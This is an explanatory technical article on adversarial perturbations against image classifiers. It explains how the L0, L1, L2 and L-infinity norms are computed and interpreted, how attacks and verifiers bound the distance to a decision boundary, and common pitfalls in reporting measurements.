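# Norms of adversarial perturbations and what their distribution says about how hard an attack had to work

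## Adversarial perturbations and the attacks that search for them

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into classes, give a wrong answer. Most research uses images. Slightly shifting the pixel values of a picture that a neural network labels correctly can make the network give it a different label, even though the picture looks the same to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported this effect for deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and named the altered inputs adversarial examples. They produced one for every sample they tried, on every network they studied. More recent theory, such as *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), treats the weakness as typical of a whole family of networks.

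Random noise of a similar size does not have this effect. Szegedy's team added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to images of handwritten digits, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. A person could hardly read the results, but the classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations that the team computed for a particular network, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced that network's accuracy to zero. The direction of the change matters far more than its size, and an attack is a program that searches for an effective direction.

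If an attack finds a very small perturbation, the classifier is fragile at that input, but a large perturbation is harder to interpret.

### An image classifier as a function

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, x. A greyscale picture of h by w pixels gives h × w numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1, and a colour picture gives three times as many, for red, green and blue. The network uses x to compute a raw score, called a logit, for each class, and outputs the class with the highest score. Many networks then apply softmax, which turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one, so that people can read them as probabilities. Softmax keeps the order of the scores, so the predicted class stays the same.

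A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length. Adding it entry by entry gives the altered image x + δ, whose values must stay between 0 and 1. A norm measures the size of δ as a single number. The four common norms are the number of changed entries, the sum of the absolute changes, the Euclidean length and the largest absolute change.

A toy classifier with two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and two classes, A and B, illustrates the margin and the decision boundary. Its score for A is 2x₁ + x₂ and its score for B is x₁ + 3x₂. The input (0.8, 0.3) scores 1.9 for A and 1.7 for B, so the classifier answers A, which we assume is correct. The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score, here 0.2. For any input to this classifier whose correct class is A, the margin is x₁ − 2x₂. The answer switches where the margin is zero, along the line x₁ = 2x₂, which is the decision boundary.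 In a real network the boundary is a folded surface in hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but the margin is still positive while the correct class leads and negative once another class overtakes it. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the margin is negative. The margin does not measure distance to the boundary, because multiplying all the scores by ten makes the margin ten times larger without moving the boundary.

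Most measurements in this field come from three collections of labelled images. MNIST contains 784-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9. CIFAR-10 contains small colour pictures in ten classes, including ships and frogs. The version of ImageNet that attack researchers use contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

### Following the gradient

The gradient of the margin lists, for each pixel, how fast the margin rises as that pixel's value rises. In the toy case it is (1, −2), so lowering the first pixel and raising the second reduces the margin. Changing each by 0.07 in these directions gives (0.73, 0.37), where A scores 1.83 and B scores 1.84, so the answer flips to B.

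Attacks on real networks follow the slope of either the margin or a loss, which measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct label. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image to raise it. Backpropagation, which training also uses, computes the slope for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, whether the image has two pixels or a hundred thousand.

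*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why tiny changes can fool a classifier. The model multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight, and the weights have average magnitude m. Changing every pixel by ε, in whichever direction its weight makes harmful, shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with n, while the largest change to any pixel stays at ε. With weights of similar size, a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 numbers) allows almost four times the shift of an MNIST image for the same change per pixel. On MNIST, one such step with ε = 0.25 made a simple softmax classifier misclassify 99.9% of the test images.

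Deep networks are only approximately linear, and only near a given input x. The gradient may point in a different direction a few steps away from x, so most attacks take a small step, recompute the gradient and repeat. The perturbation they find depends on where they start and how they choose each step.

### A fixed budget or the smallest norm

In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) describe gradient-based attacks as attempts to minimize both the norm of the perturbation and a loss whose sign is chosen so that a low value means an error. These goals conflict because a more confident error generally requires a larger perturbation. Attacks fall into two families according to how they handle this trade-off. A fixed-budget attack searches for any perturbation that causes an error and has a norm no larger than a given budget ε. A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest perturbation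 that causes an error.

The difference determines what the resulting norms mean. A histogram of norms from a fixed-budget attack mostly shows the budget the experimenter chose. On the toy classifier, for example, an attack with a budget of 0.1 for the largest change will probably use all of it and return (0.7, 0.4), well past the boundary, although a change of just over 0.067 is enough. Real attacks behave similarly. Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) point out in *GuidedRay* that two standard gradient attacks often end at the corners of the permitted region, where every pixel has changed by the full budget.

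A fixed-budget attack measures robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack at that budget. Each run of AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, measures it at only one budget. To compare AutoAttack with minimum-norm attacks in *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) ran it at ten budgets per model and drew straight lines between the points. A minimum-norm attack returns a distance for each image, and the share of distances that exceed ε estimates robust accuracy at any ε. Plotting these estimates against ε gives the robustness curve.

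### Targets, access and queries

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack has to produce one particular wrong class, so the smallest untargeted perturbation of an image is never larger than the smallest targeted one. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate alternative to running a targeted attack for every wrong class and keeping the closest result. They report separate figures for the easiest target class, a random one and the hardest, so a single network can have three quite different average norms.

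Reaching a given class can be hard even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. Yuan's team took an image and a second one from outside the target class, noted whether each pixel was brighter or darker in the second, and shifted every pixel of the first by the same amount in that direction. On CIFAR-10, this reached a randomly chosen target class at some shift size in 21% of cases. On ImageNet, with a hundred times as many classes and a different network, it did so in 0.5%. Choosing the second image from the target class raised the rates to 39% and 10%. Scionis and colleagues use targets only to guide the search, aiming at each of the nine most likely wrong classes but accepting any misclassification found along the way.

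Attacks also differ in their access to the model. A white-box attack has the network's weights and can compute its gradient, while a black-box attack has only the network's outputs. Black-box attackers sometimes attack a substitute network and hope that the perturbation also works on the target. Otherwise, they must query the target itself. If the model returns scores, the attack can estimate the gradient by changing the image slightly and measuring how the scores change, an approach that *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) describes as widely used. If the model returns only a label, small changes usually have no visible effect, so the attack has to locate the decision boundary by finding where the label flips. Label-only attacks often need up to tens of thousands of similar queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks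 with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026), though Yuan and colleagues test theirs with between 500 and 5,000.

Search effort is usually measured in queries, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. Cinà and colleagues explain that counting steps instead would be misleading, because some attacks use two passes per step and others restart several times or tune their own settings during the search. In experiments by Scionis and colleagues, 500 steps used 1,000 queries. A perturbation's norm does not show how many queries the attack used, since a norm of 0.07 could result from ten queries or ten thousand.

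### Bounds from both sides

A successful attack proves that a perturbation of the norm it found causes an error. That norm is an upper bound on the norm of the minimal perturbation, the smallest one that causes an error for that input, but the attack does not show how close the bound is to the true value. A failed attack proves even less, because the search may have missed an error that exists.

Finding a lower bound on the minimal perturbation requires a verifier, a program that examines a whole region around the input and either proves that it contains no error or finds one. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues illustrate this in *Robustness Margin* with a two-pixel image. They draw a square around the input and ask whether every point in it gets the same label. To prove that there is no error, the verifier must show that the margin stays above zero throughout the region. For the toy classifier,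 if neither pixel may change by more than 0.06, the margin can fall by at most 0.06 + 0.12, from 0.2 to 0.02, so the region contains no error. The attack found an error at 0.07, so the minimal perturbation is between 0.06 and 0.07.

For a neural network the exact problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that verifiers must therefore either approximate or use more computation to get a complete answer. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, repeat the proof at different radii to narrow down the critical epsilon, the largest radius within which an input provably keeps its correct label. In theory this number is almost equal to the minimal perturbation, but a gap remains in practice because the researchers can test only a finite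 set of radii and some runs exhaust their time or memory. Current verifiers do not scale to the largest networks, so for those networks usually only the upper bound is available.

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) measured how far an attack's perturbations exceed the true minimum. They used an MNIST network small enough to verify, with fewer than 100 hidden neurons, which is far simpler than networks in ordinary use. For each of ten images and nine wrong target classes, they ran a strong attack, then used a verifier to find the true minimum size to within a thousandth. The verifier finished in only 38 of the 90 cases. In those, measured by the largest change to any pixel, the attack's perturbations averaged 0.042 and the true minimum 0.038, with an average improvement of about 12%. In many instances, though, the true minimum was 30%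 or 40% smaller than the best perturbation the attack had found, because following the gradient had led to a local minimum, a point from which every small step looks worse. Starting the attack from random nearby points did not help much.

### Adversarial training

The main way to make a model harder to attack is adversarial training, which means attacking the model while it is learning and training it to label the perturbed inputs correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack on MNIST, and the error rate on attacked images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its standard form as two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to lower that worst-case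 loss. For the inner problem, they used a many-step attack instead of Goodfellow's one-step attack. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their best MNIST model kept an accuracy above 89% and their CIFAR-10 model kept 46%.

Results like these leave open whether the errors are now further away or only harder for the attack to find. Carlini and colleagues settled this for Mądry's method on their small network. Across 35 cases that the verifier completed both before and after adversarial training, the average minimal perturbation rose from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The norms found by the attack rose by nearly the same factor, from 0.042 to 0.18, so in this case they would have been a fair measure of the improvement even without the verifier.

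When an attack fails, an adversarial perturbation may still exist. Defensive distillation, another training method, had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner then built stronger attacks that succeeded on every image, which showed that the earlier attacks had failed because their searches were too weak.

Suppose someone has run a minimum-norm attack on a network too large for any verifier and has recorded the norms for the thousand images on which the attack succeeded. Each norm is an upper bound on the image's distance to the decision boundary. A large norm may occur because the image is far from the boundary or because the search stopped at a poor solution, and a small one may have taken few or many queries to find. What can we conclude from these norms about the model, the inputs and the attack?

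## What the L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity measures count

Before we can interpret those thousand norms, we need to know which norm the attack minimized and how the experimenter computed it. Take a perturbation δ with d entries, where δᵢ is the change to entry i and Σ means adding up over all the entries. The four measures are:

- L0 = the number of entries for which δᵢ is not zero
- L1 = Σ|δᵢ|, the total amount of change
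- L2 = √(Σδᵢ²), the Euclidean length of the perturbation
- L-infinity = max|δᵢ|, the largest change to any one entry

L0 depends only on how many entries changed, and L-infinity only on the largest change. Carlini and Wagner describe L-infinity as a budget that applies to each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels can change. L1 and L2 depend on both the number and the size of the changes, but L2 squares each change before adding. One change of 0.2 therefore counts as much as four changes of 0.1 in L2, but only as much as two in L1, so L2 can stay small when many pixels change slightly.

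Which of two perturbations is smaller can depend on the measure. The toy classifier from the previous section misclassifies the input (0.8, 0.3) if the first pixel falls by 0.07 and the second rises by 0.07, or if the second pixel alone rises by 0.11.

| Change to the two pixels | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−0.07, +0.07) | 2 | 0.14 | 0.099 | 0.07 |
| (0, +0.11) | 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

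The one-pixel change is smaller than the two-pixel change in L0 and L1 but larger in L2 and L-infinity. On real images, Scionis and colleagues associate L0 and L1 with sparse perturbations, which alter few values, and L2 and L-infinity with dense ones, which spread across the picture. They warn that a model that resists dense perturbations can still be much weaker against sparse ones, which the available benchmarks do not cover.

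### Why L0 is not a norm

L1 and L2 are two cases of a general formula, the p-norm:

‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

The Lp formula gives L1 at p = 1 and L2 at p = 2. As p grows, the largest entry dominates the sum, and the result approaches L-infinity. For the perturbation (0.3, 0.4), the formula gives 0.7 at p = 1, 0.5 at p = 2 and about 0.402 at p = 10, close to the L-infinity value of 0.4. Any p from 1 upwards is allowed, although few researchers use anything but the usual values. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tried values between 1 and 2 on several image collections. They found that p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between concentrating the perturbation on few pixels and making it vary smoothly across the image.

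L0 leaves out the outer root, because the exponent 1/p is undefined at p = 0. As p shrinks towards zero, |δᵢ|ᵖ approaches 1 for every entry that changed and stays at 0 for every other entry, so the sum approaches the number of changed entries.

*Sums and averages* (2010) defines a norm as a measure that is positive for every vector except the zero vector, is never larger for a sum than the sum of the norms, and is multiplied by |t| when the vector is multiplied by t. L0 has the first two properties but not the third, so it is not a norm under this definition. Doubling (−0.07, +0.07) to (−0.14, +0.14) doubles L1, L2 and L-infinity, but L0 stays at 2. Similarly, repeatedly halving a perturbation could make it invisible without lowering its L0.

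### How the measures limit one another

The four numbers cannot vary independently. If s stands for L0, then every perturbation obeys a chain of inequalities that *Norm Inequality* (2022), a short reference post, sets out:

L-infinity ≤ L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √s × L2 ≤ s × L-infinity

The definitions imply that L-infinity ≤ L2 ≤ L1. L2 is the square root of a sum that includes the square of the largest change, so it is at least as large as L-infinity. Squaring L1 gives the same sum plus products that are never negative, so L1 is at least as large as L2. All three are equal when only one entry changes.

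For the right half, suppose a fixed total change L1 is spread over s entries. The sum of squares is smallest when each entry gets an equal share, L1/s, which makes L2 equal to L1/√s. Any uneven split makes L2 larger, so L1 is at most √s × L2. None of the s changes is larger than L-infinity, so L2 is at most √s × L-infinity. Both limits are reached when all s entries change by the same amount.

An experimenter who does not know s can use d instead, since s is never larger than d. This gives the bounds in *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025), such as L2 ≤ √d × L-infinity. *Sums and averages* gives another bound, L2² ≤ L1 × L-infinity. When values run from 0 to 1, no entry can change by more than 1, so L2² ≤ L1 ≤ L0.

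Mathematicians call L1, L2 and L-infinity equivalent because each is at most a fixed multiple of any other. The linear algebra notes *Equivalence of vector norms* offer this as reassurance that a vector won't be small in one norm and large in another. The reassurance is weak for images because the multiples grow with d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so an L-infinity norm of 0.03 is compatible with any L2 norm from 0.03 to 1.66 and any L1 norm from 0.03 to 92.

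The inequalities are more useful for checking published figures. *Adversarial Robustness Assessment* (2019), which uses pixel values from 0 to 255, gives 765 as the largest L2 that an attack on a single colour pixel can reach. But if three values each change by at most 255, their L2 is at most √3 × 255, or about 442, and 765 is the largest possible L1. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument, which compares this maximum with a perturbation whose L2 is 356, but it would matter to anyone who used 765 as a limit.

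### Three perturbations of a CIFAR-10 image

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so d = 3,072. The table compares three perturbations of such an image. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and L0 counts each channel separately.

| Perturbation | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every value changes by 8/255 | 3,072 | 96.4 | 1.74 | 0.031 |
| All 48 values in a 4 × 4 patch change by 0.25 | 48 | 12 | 1.73 | 0.25 |
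| One black pixel turns white | 3 | 3 | 1.73 | 1 |

In the first row, L1 is 3,072 × 8/255 and L2 is √3,072 × 8/255. In the last row, three values change by 1, so L1 is 3 and L2 is √3.

The L2 norms are almost equal, while L1 and L-infinity each differ by a factor of about 32 between the first row and the last, and L0 differs by a factor of 1,024. When s values all change by the same amount c, L2 equals c√s, so making each change smaller can offset changing more values. Changing 3,072 values by 1/32 each would give an L2 norm of exactly √3, and 8/255 is very close to 1/32.

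An L2 of 1.74 alone doesn't show whether an attack tinted the whole image faintly or replaced one pixel. Reporting L1 as well would separate the two cases, because the ratio of L1 to L2 depends on how many values the change is spread across. None of the four measures directly captures how different the images look to a person.

### Scale and normalisation

*Evaluating the Evaluators (2025)* lists incorrect and inconsistent implementations among the reasons attack evaluations are hard to compare. Errors can also occur after the attack, when someone subtracts one image from the other and computes the norm of the difference.

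The simplest error is to confuse the two pixel scales. Image files use whole numbers from 0 to 255, while most papers report norms on a scale from 0 to 1. Converting from the 0–1 scale to the 0–255 scale multiplies L1, L2 and L-infinity by 255 and leaves L0 unchanged. An error of the full factor of 255 is usually easy to spot, for instance because L1 comes out larger than L0. Smaller conversion errors are harder to notice. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021) cites budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and gives their approximate 0–255 equivalents as 25, 45 and 67. The last two should be 51 and 76.5. The paper converts its own budget correctly, from 0.15 to 38/255.

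Many networks also normalise their input, shifting and scaling the pixel values before the first layer. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) found no standard way of doing this. For the Inception-v3 network, one attack tool converted a pixel value i between 0 and 255 to i/255 − 0.5, while the software library Keras converted it to 2i/255 − 1. For some other networks, Keras only subtracted the average pixel value of the training images. A subtracted constant cancels when we take the difference between two images, so only the scaling affects the norm. A change of 8 steps on the 0–255 scale has an L-infinity norm of 0.031 under the first rule, 0.063 under the second and 8 under the last.

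If the network divides each colour channel by its own standard deviation, no single factor can convert an L2 norm back to the original pixel scale, because the conversion depends on how much of the change fell in each channel. The safe procedure is to undo the normalisation on both images before subtracting them.

### What L0 counts as a change

The white pixel in the table has an L0 of 3 if we count channel values and 1 if we count pixels. Carlini and Wagner count pixels, and treat two pixels as different if any of their three colours differ. They do not think it is meaningful to let an attacker change one colour and not another, but they relax this rule when they compare their results with attacks that count channels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) and *Sparse-PGD* (2024) also count a pixel once, however many of its channels change. In *Sparse-PGD*, five separate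 patches of 3 × 3 pixels therefore have an L0 of 45, which could be as high as 135 if channels were counted.

*AutoAdversary* (2022) mixes the two ways of counting L0, by pixels and by channel values. It reports an average L0 of 320.1 on CIFAR-10 and describes this as 10.42% of pixels. But 320.1 is 10.42% of 3,072, the number of channel values in a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 1,024 pixels. The attack could have changed anywhere from about 107 pixels, if it changed all three channels in each, to about 320 pixels, or 31% of the image, if it changed one channel in each. Comparing 320 with another attack's L0 measured in pixels could therefore be off by a factor of up to three.

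L0 also depends on what counts as zero. Attacks that follow the gradient tend to change almost every value at least slightly, and an exact comparison counts every change, however small. *On the Efficacy of Metrics to Describe Adversarial Attacks* (Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, 2023) compares four adversarial CIFAR-10 images, each from a different attack. L0 is 3,072 for all four, while L1 ranges from 478 to 1,796.

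We can reproduce the effect by adding 0.0001 to each of the 3,069 values outside the white pixel. L0 rises from 3 to 3,072, while L1 rises from 3 to 3.31, L2 stays at 1.73 and L-infinity stays at 1. *Estimating Unknown Sparsity in Compressed Sensing* (2012) calls L0 highly unstable for this reason, and points out that the entries of real signals are rarely exactly zero, so L0 just gives the length of the list.

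One remedy is to count only changes above a threshold, but the count then depends on the threshold's value, which *Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (2008) calls crucial. For ordinary images, half a step on the 0–255 scale is a reasonable choice, since rounding to the nearest whole number removes any smaller change.

Duhme and colleagues argue that tiny changes are invisible, so they measure how unevenly the change is distributed instead of counting changed entries. They use the Gini index, which economists use for the concentration of wealth, and the Hoyer measure, which rescales the ratio of L1 to L2 to run from 0, when all entries are equal, to 1, when only one is nonzero. The Hoyer measure of the white pixel is 0.987, and adding the 3,069 tiny changes lowers it only to 0.983.

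### Rounding to whole pixel values

Most attacks treat pixel values as continuous, so they may return an image with a pixel value such as 131.4. Ordinary image files can't store that value, so saving the image changes the perturbation and may also undo the model's error.

Bu and colleagues tested 20 tools for finding adversarial images, mostly at their default settings, and checked whether the images still fooled the classifier after their pixel values were converted to whole numbers. For 14 of the tools, some images no longer did. On 100 ImageNet images, the success rate of Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack fell from 100% to 10%, and that of DeepFool, another attack that looks for small perturbations, fell from 100% to 23%. The success rate of an attack that changes pixel values in whole-number steps did not fall. Carlini and Wagner had expected only a slight loss of quality from their MNIST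 results.

These figures describe the software as it was in 2019, and Bu's team caution that comparisons between the tools may be unfair. The pattern still makes sense, because a minimum-norm attack tries to stop just past the decision boundary, where shifting many values by half a step can be enough to move the image back across. The attack's result becomes more fragile as the perturbation gets closer to the minimum.

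Rounding to the nearest whole number moves each value by at most half a step, or about 0.002 on the 0–1 scale. *Quantum Parity Representations* (2026) points out that this removes any perturbation whose L-infinity norm is below half a step. The classifiers in that paper take inputs that are either 0 or 1, so a step is 1 and rounding erases every change below 0.5. For ordinary images, rounding completely removes only extremely faint perturbations.

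Rounding can nevertheless change the L2 norm noticeably in a large image. With 224 × 224 pixels and three channels, a common input size for ImageNet networks, the rounding errors can have an L2 norm of up to 0.76, or about 0.44 if they are spread evenly between minus half a step and plus half a step. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) noted that attacks had already become so good that rounding strongly affected the perturbations they found.

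*DMS* (2024) notes that some programs drop the fraction and others round up, instead of rounding to the nearest whole number. Dropping the fraction affects increases and decreases differently. A pixel the attack raised by 0.9 of a step returns to its original value, while one it lowered by 0.1 of a step ends up a whole step darker.

To avoid all this, one can round the image, check that the classifier still gets it wrong, and then compute the norm. Choosing a budget that is a whole number of steps also helps. When Bu's team replaced a budget of 0.3 (76.5 steps) with 76/255 in a one-step attack on MNIST, the small gap they had measured there disappeared.

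### Averaging over a batch

Programs usually attack many images at once and store the perturbations in a single array, called a batch. To find the average norm correctly, a program must compute the norm of each image's perturbation and then average those norms. Averaging the perturbations first lets positive and negative changes cancel. If an attack brightens every value of one image by 8/255 and darkens every value of another by the same amount, each perturbation has an L2 norm of 1.74, but their average has a norm of zero. With 100 perturbations of that size whose signs are unrelated, the norm of the average would be around 0.17.

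Treating the whole batch as one long vector causes the opposite error for L2. A hundred perturbations, each with an L2 norm of 1.74, give 17.4, because L2 grows with the square root of the number of images. L-infinity becomes the largest change in any image of the batch, so a single difficult image determines the figure for all of them. Either mistake makes the reported norm depend on the batch size, so rerunning the calculation with a different batch size is a quick check.

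### The same L2 at different image sizes

If every value in an image changes by the same amount, the L2 norm of the perturbation grows with √d, where d is the number of values. The same L2 norm therefore means a much fainter change to each value in a large image than in a small one.

| Image | Number of values (d) | L2 if every value changes by 8/255 | Equal change per value that gives an L2 of 1.74 |
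|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.88 | 0.062, about 16 steps |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 1.74 | 0.031, about 8 steps |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 12.2 | 0.0045, about 1 step |

Carlini and Wagner made an ImageNet network misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, which moves a value by one step and is impossible to see. At 224 × 224, changing every value by one step gives an L2 norm of 1.52, not far below the norm from changing one CIFAR-10 pixel from black to white.

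Dividing L2 by √d gives the root-mean-square change per value, which is comparable across images of different sizes. Confusingly, some papers use "root-mean-square" as another name for L2 itself. The first perturbation in the CIFAR-10 table has a root-mean-square change of 0.031 and an L2 norm of 1.74. The standard deviation of about 0.06 that Szegedy's team reported for their MNIST perturbations corresponds to an L2 norm of about 1.7, assuming the changes average roughly zero.

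Even with this correction, robustness is not comparable across image sizes, because the same change per value has more effect in a larger image, as in Goodfellow's linear model. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that this effect grows approximately with √d for many standard architectures before training, but the proof does not give a conversion factor for trained networks. Norms are best compared between attacks or models that use images of the same size.

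### Text and embeddings

Carlini and Wagner observe that each domain needs its own measure of distance, and for text only L0 carries over directly. A language model receives a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and L0 counts the positions at which the token differs. Replacing one word counts as 1 if we count words, but may count as 2 or 3 if we count tokens. Inserting a word shifts everything after it, so researchers often use edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. L1, L2 and L-infinity make no sense for tokens, because the number that identifies a token is an arbitrary label, and token 500 is no closer to token 501 than to token 9,000. They do make sense for embeddings, the lists of numbers into which the model converts its tokens, but embeddings have no fixed range like the 0 to 1 of pixels. Multiplying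 all of a model's embeddings by ten and dividing the weights applied to them by ten would leave the model's answers unchanged but make all three norms of any perturbation ten times larger. An altered embedding may also match no token, in which case no typed text can produce it. An L2 norm of 1.74 in an embedding is therefore not comparable with 1.74 in an image, 1.74 in another model's embeddings or a change of two words.

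## The distance from an input to the decision boundary

An ideal attack would always return the minimal perturbation, so we need to know what determines its size before we can judge the norms of the perturbations that real attacks find. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the minimal perturbation of an image x as the δ with the smallest norm for which some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct class at x + δ and every value of x + δ stays within the permitted pixel range. An image has a different minimal perturbation in each norm. The definition counts a tie as an error, but a real attack has to go very slightly further.

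The distance from an input to the decision boundary is usually too hard to compute exactly for a network. For a linear classifier, a short formula gives the distance, and the same formula explains a good deal about networks.

### The formula for a linear classifier

In a linear classifier with two classes, the margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. A perturbation δ therefore changes the margin by Σwᵢδᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight on pixel value i. To reach the boundary, the perturbation has to lower the margin m to zero, so the distance in each norm depends on how much a perturbation of a given size in that norm can lower the margin.

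- **L-infinity.** The best attack moves every value by ε in its harmful direction, as in Goodfellow's linear model, and lowers the margin by ε × Σ|wᵢ|. The distance is m divided by the L1 norm of the weights.
- **L2.** A perturbation of length r does most damage when it points exactly opposite to the weights, which lowers the margin by r × √(Σwᵢ²). The distance is m divided by the L2 norm of the weights.
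- **L1.** A total change of t does most damage if all of it goes to the value with the largest weight, which lowers the margin by t × max|wᵢ|. The distance is m divided by the L-infinity norm of the weights.

The norm we divide by is the dual of the norm we use to measure the distance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) derives all three cases from Hölder's inequality, which states that |Σwᵢδᵢ| is at most ‖w‖_q × ‖δ‖ₚ when 1/p + 1/q = 1. A perturbation that removes the whole margin must have |Σwᵢδᵢ| of at least m, so ‖δ‖ₚ is at least m/‖w‖_q. The perturbations in the list have exactly this minimum norm.

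L0 needs a different method. Each value can lower the margin by at most its weight times how far it can move in the harmful direction. We sort these amounts from largest to smallest and count how many we must add to reach m. That count is the L0 distance, because no other set of the same size could lower the margin more.

For example, take four pixel values with weights 4, 2, 1 and 1 and a margin of 2, and assume for now that each value can fall as far as needed.

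| Norm | Calculation | Distance | How far each value falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 2/8 | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 |
| L2 | 2/√22 | 0.43 | 0.36, 0.18, 0.09, 0.09 |
| L1 | 2/4 | 0.5 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |
| L0 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 1 | 0.5, 0, 0, 0 |

The formula also gives the L-infinity distance of 0.067 for the two-pixel toy classifier, which had a margin of 0.2 and weights of 1 and −2.

With more than two classes, the correct class has a separate margin over each wrong class. Each margin gives its own distance, and the smallest of these is the distance to the decision boundary. The nearest wrong class may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose class B trails the correct class by 2 and the weights of that margin have an L1 norm of 8, while class C trails by 3 with an L1 norm of 20. The L-infinity distance is 2/8 = 0.25 to B and 3/20 = 0.15 to C.

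### When a pixel runs out of room

Now suppose that the first of the four pixels has a value of 0.3. It can't fall below 0, so it can lower the margin by at most 4 × 0.3 = 1.2. Lowering the second pixel by 0.4 supplies the remaining 0.8 with the least total change. The L0 distance rises from one to two, and the L1 distance from 0.5 to 0.7. The L2 distance rises only from 0.43 to 0.44, because the best L2 perturbation already used all four pixels and needs just a small adjustment. The L-infinity distance stays at 0.25, since no pixel had to fall by as much as 0.3.

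The margin and the weights are the same as before. The image is harder to attack only because one of its pixels is dark. If none of the four pixels could fall by more than 0.2, the margin could drop by at most 1.6, and no adversarial perturbation would exist.

Croce and Hein show how to account for the pixel range exactly for L1, L2 and L-infinity, in about the time it takes to sort the pixels. A common shortcut, which DeepFool uses, is to ignore the range and then clip any value that falls outside it. In our example, clipping the best L2 perturbation leaves a margin of about 0.25, so the classifier still classifies the input correctly.

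### Gradients in place of weights

For a network, the gradient of the margin can take the place of a linear classifier's fixed pixel weights, so the estimated distance is the margin divided by the dual norm of the gradient. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (2018) uses this estimate in training, penalizing any image closer to the boundary than a chosen distance. Several attacks use the same estimate to choose their next step.

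For many networks the estimate is exact over a small region. Croce and Hein point out that a ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is made of linear pieces. The formula gives the true distance if the nearest boundary point lies in the same piece as the image, but the gradient may be different if that point lies in another piece.

Curvature can cause a large error in the linear estimate. Suppose that moving a distance t in some direction changes the margin to 2 − 4t + ct². The gradient at the image gives only the slope of 4, so the linear estimate is 2/4 = 0.5 for every value of c, even though the true distance depends on c.

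| c | Where the margin reaches zero |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.67 |
| −6 | 0.33 |
| 2.5 | Never: the margin stops falling at 0.4 |

*Neural Expansion* (2026) gives the exact distance to the boundary along a direction as the sum of the margin and a remainder, divided by the slope. The remainder is the linear prediction's error at the boundary. For c = 1.5, the remainder is 0.67, and (2 + 0.67)/4 gives the correct distance, which is also 0.67. The formula can't replace a search because we can't calculate the remainder without knowing where the boundary is.

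We can guarantee a minimum distance to the boundary by using the steepest slope instead of the slope at the image. If the margin never falls faster than L per unit of distance, the boundary is at least m/L away. For c = −6, the slope steepens from 4 to 8 on the way to the boundary, so the guaranteed minimum is 0.25, while the true distance is 0.33. Zhao notes that a single L for the whole network is easy to state but often far too loose to be useful.

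The linear estimate can also fail when the gradient is almost zero, because dividing a margin by a tiny gradient gives an enormous distance whether or not the boundary is that far away. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume*, a 2026 paper, found vanishingly small gradients at points far from the boundary, where the network's output had levelled off. A one-step gradient attack was much worse at locating the boundary from points that weren't close to the training data.

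For small perturbations of ordinary images, the linear estimate is more accurate. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* compares CIFAR-10 networks with different kinds and strengths of robust training, using attacks that could change each value by up to 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's loss gradient almost completely determined how vulnerable it was. This result concerns averages over many images, so the estimate could still be poor for any one of them. It is likely to be least reliable for L0 attacks, which change a few pixels by large amounts and so move the input far from the point where we measured the gradient.

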